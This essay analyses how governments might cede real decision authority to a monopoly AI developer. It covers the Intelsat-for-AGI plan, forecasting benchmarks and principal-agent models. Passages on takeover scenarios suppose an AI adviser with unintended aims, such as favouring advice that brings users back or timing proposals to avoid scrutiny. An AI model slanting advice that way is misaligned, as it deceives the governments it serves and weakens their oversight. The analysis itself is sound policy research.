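# Governments' dependence on a monopoly AI developer for policy advice

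## A single AI developer and the governments it would advise

Governments already put policy questions to AI systems. They would depend on a monopoly developer for that advice if a single organisation built all of the most capable systems, and if ministers and officials relied on those systems to forecast events, analyse policy and prepare negotiations. No such organisation exists as of December 2026. Researchers have drawn up fairly detailed plans for one, but the plans cover who should own it more fully than the effects of governments taking its advice. It is an open question whether such a developer could in practice end up making decisions that every law and treaty still left to governments.

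*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A *monopoly developer* is the only body that can build frontier AI, either because it is so far ahead that nobody else can keep up or because governments forbid everyone else to try. It could be a company, a state project, or a *consortium* that several states own and govern jointly. A *member state* votes in the consortium, while a *non-member state* only uses its systems. The *model specification* (some call it a constitution) is the document in which a developer sets out how it wants its AI to behave and whose instructions the AI should follow, so whoever controls it has some influence over every answer that every government gets from the AI.

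### The Intelsat for AGI plan

The philosopher William MacAskill described such a consortium in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), a Forethought research note that ends with a draft treaty in plain English. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. He expects many of the specifics to be wrong and wanted something concrete enough for others to criticise.

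Nine countries would found the project. The US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group so that China is more likely to join later. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt.

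In the summary of the plan, members would agree to ban all frontier training outside the project, which would leave no government with a frontier adviser of its own. The draft treaty is looser. It would let a member train a model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic used in training) if the project approved and inspectors could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. A government might then have its own frontier adviser, but it would need permission from the same body whose advice it wanted to check.

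Each country's votes would match its share of the equity. The US would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population. Later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could buy too, but without voting rights. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. For MacAskill, major decisions are those about the fundamental parts of the model specification, the deployment of models, and any release of model weights, which are the learned numbers that would let anyone run a copy.

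The US, the largest member, could block any major decision, because everyone else together holds at most 48%. With the support of all eight other founders, it would have 67%, just over the two-thirds threshold. It could reach two-thirds alone if companies bought the whole 23% and the count excluded shares without a vote, since it would then hold 52 of 77 voting shares, or 67.5%. The only remaining check would be the separate consent of six of the nine founders, which the draft treaty omits.

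Countries outside the project would be in good standing as long as they did not train frontier models without permission and, in the treaty text, did not launch cyber attacks or other aggression against members. In return they would get cheap but restricted access to the systems, the right to trade in AI products, some equity, and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that lost its standing would lose all of these benefits. Under the treaty text, members would decide by a two-thirds vote whether a country had lost its standing. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would have seats on the board of governors, so a typical non-member could use the AI adviser but would have almost no say over it.

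Helping people make decisions is part of the plan's purpose. The draft treaty lists improving the reasoning, decision-making and cooperation of individuals and groups among the marks of "beneficial" AGI. A companion paper summarised in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) goes further, proposing that international projects restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. A consortium that followed this approach would be trying to become a good adviser.

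### Who wants such a project, and what its author fears

MacAskill thinks an international project is the most desirable of the feasible options, compared with a US-only government project, regulated private companies or a project under the United Nations, but he is not confident of this. He favors it mainly because he expects that even a short monopoly would let the developer slow down when progress became dangerously fast, and that shared control would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Forethought describes the whole series as closer to work in progress and does not plan to continue this line of research.

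Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, lists an American "Manhattan project", a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory, and the Intelsat model, which he credits to MacAskill and Rose Hadshar. Bostrom himself prefers private companies with shareholders all over the world. In one version of his scheme, however, governments would favour a single AGI company, hinder its competitors and let it buy them up, which would also result in a monopoly or close to it. He does not take a side between that version and one with several companies. A single developer could therefore emerge even if the Intelsat plan is not adopted.

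MacAskill worries that his proposed arrangement is novel, that a bureaucratic body could make slow and poor decisions, and that power could become more concentrated than it would among well-regulated private developers. He concedes that the founding group would be unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. He proposes mostly physical safeguards: half of the data centres would be outside the US, leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and each founder would keep part of the encrypted weights, so that unlocking them would require at least two-thirds of the founders.

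These measures guard against a member that tries to seize the machines. They would not affect a consortium that kept all its promises and whose advice everyone followed. One provision in the draft treaty does relate to advice. An example it gives of a constraint on the model specification is that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person.

### Power through superiority and power through advice

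In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar consider whether the first AGI project might end up governing the world, though their argument does not depend on the project advising governments. They argue that if developers can reliably make AI behave as intended, the first project to build AGI must choose a model specification. The obvious arrangement is to give the project's governing board the final say, including where the specification is unclear or someone wants to change it. By default, the board would then control how the project's AI systems behave, and how any systems they go on to build behave.

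An "intelligence explosion" is a period in which AI speeds up AI research and progress feeds on itself. If the explosion is large enough, the project soon has superintelligence and, unless others check it quickly, a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so great that it could dominate the world completely. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very fast, or disarm every other military power without bloodshed, as MacAskill and Hadshar imagine. The project would then decide what happens next, including whether to hand power back. MacAskill and Hadshar take this outcome seriously as a possibility, but it depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the explosion is, and they draw only tentative policy lessons from it.

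The advisory route shares only its first step, control of the model specification, with the scenario MacAskill and Hadshar have in mind. It requires governments to ask for advice, to get better advice than they could elsewhere, and to make a habit of following it, but it requires no intelligence explosion or means of coercion. The resulting power would be weaker than in their scenario, because governments would keep their armies, their courts and their right to refuse. The process could also start with much less capable systems, and no single event need mark the change.

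The two routes overlap a little. Forethought's list of what a superintelligent project might do includes manoeuvring others into doing what it wants without military force, which is close to influence through advice. But in that scenario the project is already far ahead of everyone else, and influence is only one of many methods available to it.

Which developers look dangerous also depends on whether the concern is a developer becoming a world government or giving slanted advice. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because its home state starts with far more hard power, can monitor it and can take it over by force. Hard power is less useful against slanted advice, since a government has to notice the slant before it can respond.

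### What governments would ask for, and how good AI is at it

Governments would want roughly three kinds of help: forecasting, analysis and negotiation. A forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a ceasefire holding until spring or inflation passing 4%. Analysis covers the work between a question and a decision, such as gathering evidence, listing options, estimating costs and drafting. Help with negotiation means working out what the other side wants and would accept, and proposing terms. Forecasts are the easiest to check afterwards, because people can compare them with what happened. There is no comparable test for an analysis of pension reform, and a negotiation happens once, so nobody learns what a different opening offer would have brought.

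Forecasting is therefore where the evidence on AI is firmest, and AI systems have caught up with very good human forecasters within about a year. ForecastBench is a standing test that compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026 by the test's operators at the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from a company called Cassi AI, and the group also included entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events and require more judgement than extending a data series.

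In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tim Harford (2026) explains that a forecaster who was always certain and always right would score 100, and one who called everything 50-50 would score 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and general-purpose chatbots without special tuning a little over 61. Even the best are closer to guessing than to perfect foresight. The comparison with superforecasters is also imperfect, because they last gave their predictions in 2024, on different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for this statistically, but admits that the adjustment grows less reliable over time.

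The forecasting platform Metaculus has people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. In the spring 2026 round of its open tournament, the Metaculus Cup, the best AI entry came third. Robert de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August, while the summer round was still running. Agence France-Presse reported in October that AI systems had finished that round first and second, and that no AI had won the Cup before. De Neufville, who works with one of the competing companies, cautions that such tournaments are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

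Metaculus runs a stricter test as well, in which a team of ten professional forecasters meets a team of the ten best bots. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a draw:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
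| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Still, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Professionals also took six of the top ten individual places, down from nine the season before.

For a government, price and speed may matter as much as a small gain in accuracy. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. De Neufville estimates that an AI does in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

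The scores are less informative about the questions that governments most need to ask. A minister usually wants to know whether unemployment will rise if the government adopts a certain policy. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them. The experts whom Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions and expected it to improve gradually.

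A correct conditional forecast, whether from an AI or a person, can also mislead a government about what a policy does, because some third factor may cause both the policy and the bad outcome. Researchers at the institute are studying this problem with a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change one decision and watch what follows. Nobody can rerun a real budget this way, so AI is best proven on the questions where a government could most easily have caught its mistakes.

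*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that an "AI superforecaster" is usually a frontier model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that leads it through a long research process. Many of the start-ups on the forecasting leaderboards are therefore customers of the frontier developers. If only one frontier developer remained, a ministry could still buy forecasts from several firms, but they would all be using much the same model.

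### How governments use AI advice today

*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the American think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, signed "OneGov" agreements for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini in August 2025. Some departments have since given frontier models to all their staff. Congressional offices mostly use the same commercial products as the public, for background research, bill summaries, and draft memos and letters. This is junior work, but it determines what senior people read before they make up their minds.

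Britain first tried its own AI assistant for civil servants, Redbox, which could summarise documents and put them into the form of a Cabinet note. In summer 2025 it had more than 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a study by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group in Germany and Switzerland, reports that the government was winding Redbox down by October. Microsoft's Copilot had become free to many departments, which hastened the closure. The Cabinet Office turned to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT Enterprise for 2,500 civil servants. Redbox had itself depended on the big developers, since it was software built around models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Switzerland's GovGPT similarly runs on a model from Meta, though that model's weights are public.

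Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool, which he did not name, on his government's "active pension" bill and found its output astonishing, down to the wording. Karsten Wildberger, his digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the system his unsorted ideas, asks it to organize them and add two or three more, thinks about the result and repeats the process, usually four or five times.

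Freedom-of-information requests have revealed very little beyond this. *New Scientist* obtained the seven questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. They were tame, and included which podcasts he should appear on, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, and what "digital inclusion" means. The British government rejected later, broader requests as vexatious. When AlgorithmWatch asked for Wildberger's prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots at all in his function as minister. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its own minister, and the chancellery's reply was overdue when the group published. The digital ministry's answer is consistent with the *Die Zeit* interview only if thinking about his portfolio falls outside Wildberger's function as minister.

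Nobody outside government can say how far AI advice has already changed decisions. In April 2025 observers noticed that the formula behind new US tariffs matched one that several chatbots suggest to "solve" trade deficits, but AlgorithmWatch concedes that the link cannot be proved and does not claim that officials hand their decisions over to chatbots. The record shows that officials at every level, up to ministers, use these systems while ideas are taking shape, and that outsiders can seldom see this use.

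All of this happens in a market with several competing developers. The OneGov agreements cover three rival products, and in 2025 the Pentagon signed with four frontier companies, for up to $200 million each, as the Foundation for American Innovation notes. An official who doubts one system's answer can ask another, which would be impossible for a government with only one possible supplier. A department that distrusts a supplier can also leave, as British departments left Redbox within months. The foundation still worries that a handful of developers could influence many offices by slightly changing their models' answers. Bostrom points out that when one of several competing companies declines to offer a product, another may offer it instead. Present experience can therefore show how officials come to rely on AI, but only part of what a monopoly would do with that reliance.

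## How decisions can move while legal authority stays where it is

An official who signs a chatbot's draft gives up no legal power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a possible future in which this goes further, with politicians still making the decisions in name while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Whether those politicians would have lost authority depends on whether authority means the right to decide or control over the outcome. Economists have studied the difference between the two for decades, mostly in companies.

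### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the company's divisions propose. A country's president has real authority over only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

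Herbert Simon, whose definition of authority Aghion and Tirole start from, wrote in 1951 that a worker accepts a boss's authority by letting the boss choose what the worker does, within an "area of acceptance". The sociologist Max Weber had already given a reason why control moves away from the people who hold the right to decide. His essay on bureaucracy, reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, describes the political "master" of trained officials, whether a parliament, a president, a king or the people, as "a dilettante facing the expert". Officials own none of the machinery of government, but they know things that their master does not. A superior can always overrule them, but will usually prefer not to if the officials know much more and want roughly the same things.

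One way to tell who had real authority over a decision is to ask whether different advice, based on the same facts, would have changed it. Suppose an AI system recommends raising the pension age to 68 and the cabinet agrees. If the cabinet would have chosen 66 had the same system made an equally polished case for it from the same population figures, then whoever shaped the recommendation had real authority over the decision. If ministers would have noticed that the case for 66 was weak, they kept that authority.

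The share of advice that a government approves is a poor substitute for this test, because a government that approves 95% of its adviser's proposals may have reached the same view independently every time. Aghion and Tirole suggest other signs, such as whom the decisions benefit, whom people court, and how often superiors overrule their subordinates, corrected for proposals that subordinates don't make because they expect a refusal. If industries stopped lobbying ministers and began lobbying the developer about its model specification, that would suggest they thought the developer was making the decisions. Experiments can come closer to the test by varying the quality of the advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), for instance, people who saw an AI's suggestions on questions where it was unsure adopted 61% of the wrong suggestions.

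Influence is weaker than real authority, though the difference is one of degree. A trade union that persuades a minister has influenced her, but she could still weigh its case against the employers' case and what she already knew. An adviser has real authority when the decision-maker would follow almost any advice it gave. Legal delegation is different in kind because the law itself transfers the right to decide, as when a parliament lets an independent central bank set interest rates. A veto is a right to block a decision but not to choose one, like the veto the US would have over major decisions in the Intelsat plan. A cabinet that can refuse any proposal but cannot develop an alternative has little more than a veto in practice, even if the constitution gives it full power to decide.

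A signature is therefore weak evidence that the signer controls the decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats human approval as substantive only when the person approving can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds competence and time to these conditions. Ministers often lack both, whether or not they use AI.

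### A model of approval

Aghion and Tirole model these ideas with a superior and a subordinate, who can be read here as a government and its adviser. The government faces several options that look alike at first. The best one for the government would bring it a benefit of B. At least one is so bad that choosing none, which brings zero, is better than choosing blindly.

The government and the adviser each try to find out what the options are worth, and each learns either everything or nothing. The government succeeds with probability E and the adviser with probability e. The government spends g(E) on its economists, statisticians and diplomats, and each further step towards certainty costs more than the last.

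The adviser, if it knows the answer, recommends the option that it prefers. For an AI adviser this means whatever its training and model specification lead it to recommend, so the system need not want anything. The government can expect a share α of its best result from that option. This share is the congruence between the two, and it lies above 0 and at most at 1. A government that knows the answer itself picks its own favourite and has no need of the advice. A government that does not know approves the proposal, because αB is better than nothing. Its expected payoff is

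EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

The first term covers cases where the government knows. The second covers cases where the government does not know, the adviser does, and the government approves.

With B = 100, E = 0.1, e = 0.95 and α = 0.6, the government knows little itself and has an excellent adviser whose aims only partly match its own.

| Situation | Chance | Payoff to the government | Contribution to the average |
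|---|---|---|---|
| The government knows the best option | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Only the adviser knows, and the government approves | 85.5% | 60 | 51.3 |
| Neither knows, and nothing happens | 4.5% | 0 | 0 |

In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that the government and the adviser prefer the same option, and when they differ, the adviser's option is worth nothing to the government. The government's payoff before costs is 61.3, and the adviser settles 85.5% of cases, though it has no legal right to settle any. In 34.2% of all cases, the government would sign something it would have rejected had it known more. In another 51.3%, it would sign what it would have chosen anyway. The adviser has real authority in both groups, because a different recommendation would have produced a different decision. A government that looked only for bad outcomes would miss the second group, which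 makes up more than half of the decisions it had lost control of.

A better adviser both raises the government's payoff and shifts more control to the adviser. With a much weaker adviser (e = 0.3), the same government would get only 26.2 before costs, and the adviser would settle 27% of cases.

### Why a better adviser weakens the case for knowing things oneself

Suppose the government considers hiring more economists, which would raise E slightly. In the additional cases where it knew the answer, it would gain B. It would also lose what the adviser would have brought it in those cases, which is eαB on average. The marginal value of the government's own knowledge is therefore

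B − eαB = B(1 − eα).

With the weak adviser (e = 0.3) this comes to 82, and with the excellent one (e = 0.95) to 43, so one more percentage point of E is worth 0.82 in the first case and 0.43 in the second. A sensible government stops hiring when the next step costs as much as it brings. If costs rise with the square of E, the government will keep only about half as much knowledge of its own with the excellent adviser as with the weak one, even without any deception or laziness. It always has some reason to keep independent capacity while α is below 1. When α is 0.6, for example, even an adviser that always knew the answer would leave a marginal value of 40.

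The civil servants may reach the same point before their minister does. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, added an AI to the model as a third party. An employer has a human agent, who chooses how hard to work at finding the answer, and an AI, which finds it with some fixed probability at no extra cost. A better AI makes the human's work matter less often, so the human does less. Athey and colleagues call this falling "asleep at the wheel". In their simplest numerical case, staff who share the employer's aims always find the best project when they have no AI, and the payoff is 100. With an AI that finds the answer half the time, they work half as hard and the payoff drops to 75. The case assumes better staff than most employers have, and a perfect AI would bring the payoff back to 100. But an employer with an imperfect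 AI might do better with a less reliable one, or with none.

Whether better advice drives out independent knowledge depends on how the two combine. Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, point out that in the original model the two sides' efforts are substitutes, so whatever the superior learns makes the subordinate's work redundant. In their own version, the subordinate comes up with ideas and the superior finds out how good each one is. The superior's work is then more valuable when the subordinate produces more ideas to examine. Their example is Steve Jobs, who once asked Apple's designers for 50 versions of a cardboard box.

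Aghion and Tirole mention a variant of their model in which the superior begins to investigate only after receiving a proposal. The value of investigating is then B(1 − α), or 40 in the example, however often the adviser finds an answer. So an adviser who finds answers more often mainly weakens a government's incentive to build capacity in advance, such as a statistical office or a team that maintains a model of the economy. The incentive to check a proposal once it has been made is affected less. But a government usually needs capacity built in advance to check proposals well, and a budget cut is more likely to shrink the statistical office than to stop a minister from asking questions.

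### When the adviser's aims move away

Congruence (α) has stayed the same so far, but it could fall from 0.6 to 0.3 if the developer changed the model specification or a new majority in the consortium had different priorities. The comparison here is between a government that has kept E at 0.5 and one that has let it fall to 0.1. Both have the excellent adviser, and the payoffs are before subtracting the cost of knowledge.

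| | α = 0.6 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Government with E = 0.5 | 78.5 | 64.25 |
| Government with E = 0.1 | 61.3 | 35.65 |
| Difference | 17.2 | 28.6 |

When the adviser's aims move, the knowledgeable government loses 14.25 and the dependent one loses 25.65. Independent capacity works partly as insurance, and like other insurance it looks like a waste in good years. Suppose that keeping E at 0.5 rather than 0.1 costs 20 a year. While α is 0.6, the extra knowledge brings only 17.2, so a finance ministry would be right to cut the capacity. After α falls, the knowledge would bring 28.6, and the same cut would leave the government 8.6 worse off. If the capacity cost more than 28.6, it would not pay for itself even then.

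In the model, the government can easily correct this mistake because it knows α and chooses E afresh. A real government must first notice that congruence has fallen, which takes some of the knowledge it has given up, and then rebuild that knowledge. How quickly people lose the skill to judge an AI's advice is an empirical question, but *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) gives one reason for concern. If people learn mainly from an AI's failures, they need more practice to keep their skill as those failures become rarer.

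### Overload, urgency and many owners

Aghion and Tirole describe several conditions that make a superior more likely to approve without looking, and a consortium would create some of them. One is overload. A superior divides its attention among all the matters under its authority, so each additional matter makes it harder to look closely at the others. If the burden on the superior rises with the square of the total attention it gives, doubling the number of matters halves the attention that each one gets. The consortium's board would be responsible for a system that answered questions from many ministries in many countries. A cabinet that used the system to prepare every file would be less overloaded than the board, but it might well receive more files than before because drafting them would take little work.

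Overload has a benefit in a company, because subordinates who expect to get their way work harder at finding good projects. Aghion and Tirole show that the best-run firm in their model is always somewhat overloaded for this reason. An AI system does not need such encouragement, but the developer's staff might, because a company or consortium has more reason to invest in its policy advice if governments actually follow it. Still, a government that loses control to an AI probably gets less in return than a manager who loses control to an ambitious employee.

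Urgency can be worked out more exactly. Each day spent checking delays the benefits of the adviser's plan, but brings some chance of finding a better one. If one leaves out interest rates, the government should sign at once when

α/(1 − α) ≥ hT,

where h is the chance per day of finding the best option at the start of the investigation, and T is the number of days for which the decision will matter. With α at 0.6, the left side is 1.5. If h is 10% a day, any decision that matters for less than 15 days deserves an immediate signature. A government facing a run on its banks would sign, and one writing a ten-year energy plan would study it first. Aghion and Tirole note that an adviser whose aims differ from its superior's might therefore want to deliver a proposal late, although the lateness could itself arouse suspicion.

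The effect of having many owners is less clear. When several partners share the benefits of good oversight, each has a reason to leave the work to the others. If a single owner would find the answer 10% of the time, and costs again rise with the square of effort, nine equal owners who pooled their findings would each find it about 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of them found it would be just under 9%, so free-riding alone does little damage in this case. If costs rose steeply enough, nine owners could even do better than one.

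In the Intelsat plan, the eight smaller founders would hold an average of less than 2% each, which gives them little reason to pay for inspecting a shared system. Each would still bear the full consequences of bad advice about its own affairs. A non-member state would too, and it would have no seat from which to inspect the system.

Owners also disagree, which may lead each to investigate for itself because it does not trust the others. An owner with a veto can also block proposals it dislikes. In more collegial bodies, however, a subordinate can sometimes get its way by playing its superiors off against each other. Which effect is stronger depends on the voting rules and on how closely each owner's aims match the adviser's. For most decisions under the Intelsat plan, the US would in effect be the only superior.

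### The objection that approval is sensible and can be withdrawn

A government might reply that all this describes good management. In the worked example, ignoring the adviser would give it a payoff of 10 instead of 61.3. Even after congruence fell to 0.3, following the advice would yield 35.65. In the model, an ignorant government gains from approving proposals whenever α is above zero, so it loses only in comparison with a better-informed version of itself. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) goes further, arguing that people can be rational to accept an AI's advice even when their own judgement would be more accurate, if the improvement is too small to justify the effort of working out the answer.

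The government could also change its mind. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top of every organisation. Any authority that subordinates have is informal and comes from a "relational contract", an understanding that no court enforces and that both sides keep because each expects to gain more from continuing the relationship than from breaking it. A developer's authority over governments would also be informal, and governments could withdraw it.

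Formal authority gives a government some power even when it knows nothing about the matter. If one of the options would be a disaster, the government can refuse to sign until the adviser shows that its proposal is not that one, as Aghion and Tirole explain in a footnote. This works if the government can easily verify the proof. It can check a legal citation or a column of figures, but it can't check a prediction of how employers will respond to a new tax in ten years in the same way.

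The objection is right that following good advice is not an error, and that a power the government can withdraw is less dangerous than one fixed by treaty. But withdrawal involves some loss. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who let a project start and can stop it later, though at a loss. Suppose reversing a decision would lose 30 units of value, and the government discovers that another option would have been worth 20 units more. It will leave the decision alone. If an adviser's recommendations always fell short by 20 units, the government would never reverse a decision based on them, even if it noticed the shortfall every time.

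A relational contract also works best when both sides can walk away. A manager can replace a subordinate, but a government that distrusted a monopoly developer would have no other adviser of the same quality. Still, proof that the developer had slanted advice to one government would damage its standing with all the others. That risk may restrain the developer strongly, but only to the extent that somebody is likely to find the proof, and governments that had let their own expertise decline would be poorly equipped to look for it.

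The larger difficulty is that a government can revoke each approval more easily than it can undo their combined effect. The model covers one decision, but governments make thousands, and each time officials approve a file without working through it, they become slightly less able to judge the next. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a loss of control that happens through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. A government can overturn last week's advice with another signature, but to reopen a forecasting unit that closed five years ago it needs a budget, a head and several years of recruitment.

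### The argument in five premises

The case that a monopoly developer could come to hold real authority over governments can now be set out as follows.

1. The developer's system gives far better advice than any alternative open to governments.
2. Governments mostly follow that advice.
3. They lose the ability to check it.
4. The people who shape the system have aims of their own and can act on them through its advice.
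5. Leaving the system is costly.

If all five premises hold, the developer gains control over many decisions, even though no law or treaty has changed who has the right to make them. Each premise can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and each could be true in one policy area, such as trade, but false in another, such as policing.

Giving better advice does not by itself make an adviser powerful. Weber pointed out that if being indispensable were enough, slaves would have ruled the economies that depended on their labour. But his comparison does not fit a government that cannot check its adviser's work, because a master could see whether the slaves had ploughed the field. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that dependence becomes rational and durable once approving a polished draft takes less work than reconstructing the record behind it. The rulers Weber described dealt with their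 dependence by setting one expert against another, but a monopoly would take away the most useful rival experts.

Decisions may shift to AI developers even without a monopoly. One expert surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) imagined people delegating key decisions to the tools of the two leading AI companies, which would increase the practical influence of the companies' owners. But if the tools give a government different advice, the government at least learns that it has a choice to make.

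The premise about aims can hold without a plot. Park's *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes "stacked delegation", in which an organisation hands judgement to an AI system whose limits an outside vendor has already set. The organisation can change its instructions to the system and its staff can change their questions, but neither can change the training, which determines the range of recommendations the system will make. Even a developer with decent motives would have decided how its system weighs growth against equality, or caution against speed, for every government that asked. If the developer had no aims that bore on policy, and its system had no leanings, governments could still follow mistaken advice, but they would not be carrying out anybody else's wishes.

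How long the arrangement lasts depends on how hard it is for the government to leave. Suspicion of the adviser is enough to justify switching only if leaving is easy. Otherwise the government needs proof, and it may have to ask the adviser's own system to help find it.

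## Whose aims the advice could serve

Advice from a consortium's AI system could serve the aims of the member states that vote, the staff who train the models, or a hired company that may do most of the engineering. The system may also have leanings that none of them chose, and its advice could end up serving nobody. A vote by the member states could correct a slant from one of these sources but leave a slant from another in place, or even cause it.

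### The candidates for control

The voting majority can influence the advice most openly, by writing its preferences into the model specification. Under the Intelsat plan, the US veto over major decisions would also make it hard to change a specification that suited the US. If the consortium published the specification, other governments could at least read it and object.

The developer's staff handle details that no board will ever look at. They choose the training examples, write the guidelines for grading answers, and run the tests. They also write the standing instructions that the system receives before each user's question, and someone with the right access could change these after outside evaluators have finished. Staff can slant advice without being corrupt. For example, economists who believe in free trade will tend to grade a case for tariffs as weak.

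A contracted company has owners, other products and plans for after the contract. It would gain if governments taxed AI lightly, bought more computing power and renewed the project's mandate. It would also know how the training really worked, so a board that dismissed it might have to do without a good adviser for a while.

The advice could serve the AI system's own aims, because training rewards behaviour on particular examples and different aims can produce the same behaviour on those examples. A system might learn to favour advice that brings governments back with more questions, although nobody intended this. Members could vote to retrain it if they noticed.

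Governments could also lose control without anyone gaining it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, states need citizens less, and elections and laws lose a support they have always had. Competition speeds this up, because an institution that keeps people in jobs that AI could do faster falls behind one that doesn't. This could happen even if no AI system sought power and each did just what its users asked.

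In policy advice, the drift could start with a grading habit. If graders prefer answers with clear numbers, then over thousands of files the system would come to favour policies whose benefits are easy to count. Governments might then build more roads and fund less preventive social work, although no member, employee or company had wanted that. Unlike with earlier kinds of institutional drift, a government could ask its adviser whether officials were losing control, and an honest system would tell it. But officials would have to think of asking, and then follow advice to rely less on a tool they found useful.

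### From the specification to an answer

Suppose the specification includes an instruction to give due weight to international stability, and a government asks whether to leave a trade agreement. The instruction does not settle how many jobs stability is worth. The system learns how to make that trade-off in training. It first learns from a large body of text, in which some views of trade are more common than others. Then people, or other AI systems that apply the specification, compare its answers, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. If they regularly prefer answers that warn against leaving, the system learns to give that warning, even in cases they never compared.

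Members can vote to change the sentence, replace the managers, order new training or withdraw a model. Votes work best against a slant that is visible and that most members dislike. They don't help non-member states, or an outvoted member for whom the majority's preference is the slant. If every member shares an assumption, for instance that governments should adopt AI quickly, nobody will propose a correction. Even a successful vote changes only the text and the orders to staff, so somebody still has to check whether the advice has changed.

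### What a known bias does to advice

Governments might not need to remove a slant in the advice if they could allow for it. In economists' standard model of this problem, an adviser's *bias* is how far, and in which direction, the adviser would like to move the decision. This differs from the congruence discussed earlier, which measures how much a government gains from the adviser's preferred option.

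A non-member state might have to decide how far to open its economy to the consortium's AI products, on a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). The best choice for the state, ω, is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale. The adviser knows ω, but the government does not. If the government chooses a, its loss is (a − ω)², while the adviser's loss is (a − ω − b)², where b is the adviser's bias. Economists call this "cheap talk" because sending a message does not itself add to the adviser's loss and the government cannot verify what it is told.

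Suppose the adviser wants the government to settle on a number that is higher than the right answer by b = 0.1. If the government believed every number it heard, an adviser that knew the right answer to be 0.5 would report 0.6. A government that expected this would subtract 0.1, and the adviser would then do better to report 0.7. The government therefore can't rely on precise reports. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the adviser instead reveals only which of several intervals contains the answer.

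*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) works through the uniform case. Each interval must be 4b longer than the one before it. With two intervals and a bias of b = 0.1, the lengths are 0.3 and 0.7, so the adviser can credibly report only whether ω lies below or above 0.3. The government then picks the middle of the reported interval, 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser that knows ω is 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting. Three intervals would not fit on the scale at this bias. At b = 0.25, the second interval would have to be longer than the first by the whole length of the scale, which leaves no room for a first interval, so the adviser conveys nothing.

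The formulas also give the government's average loss when it listens and then decides. If it let the adviser decide instead, its loss would be b².

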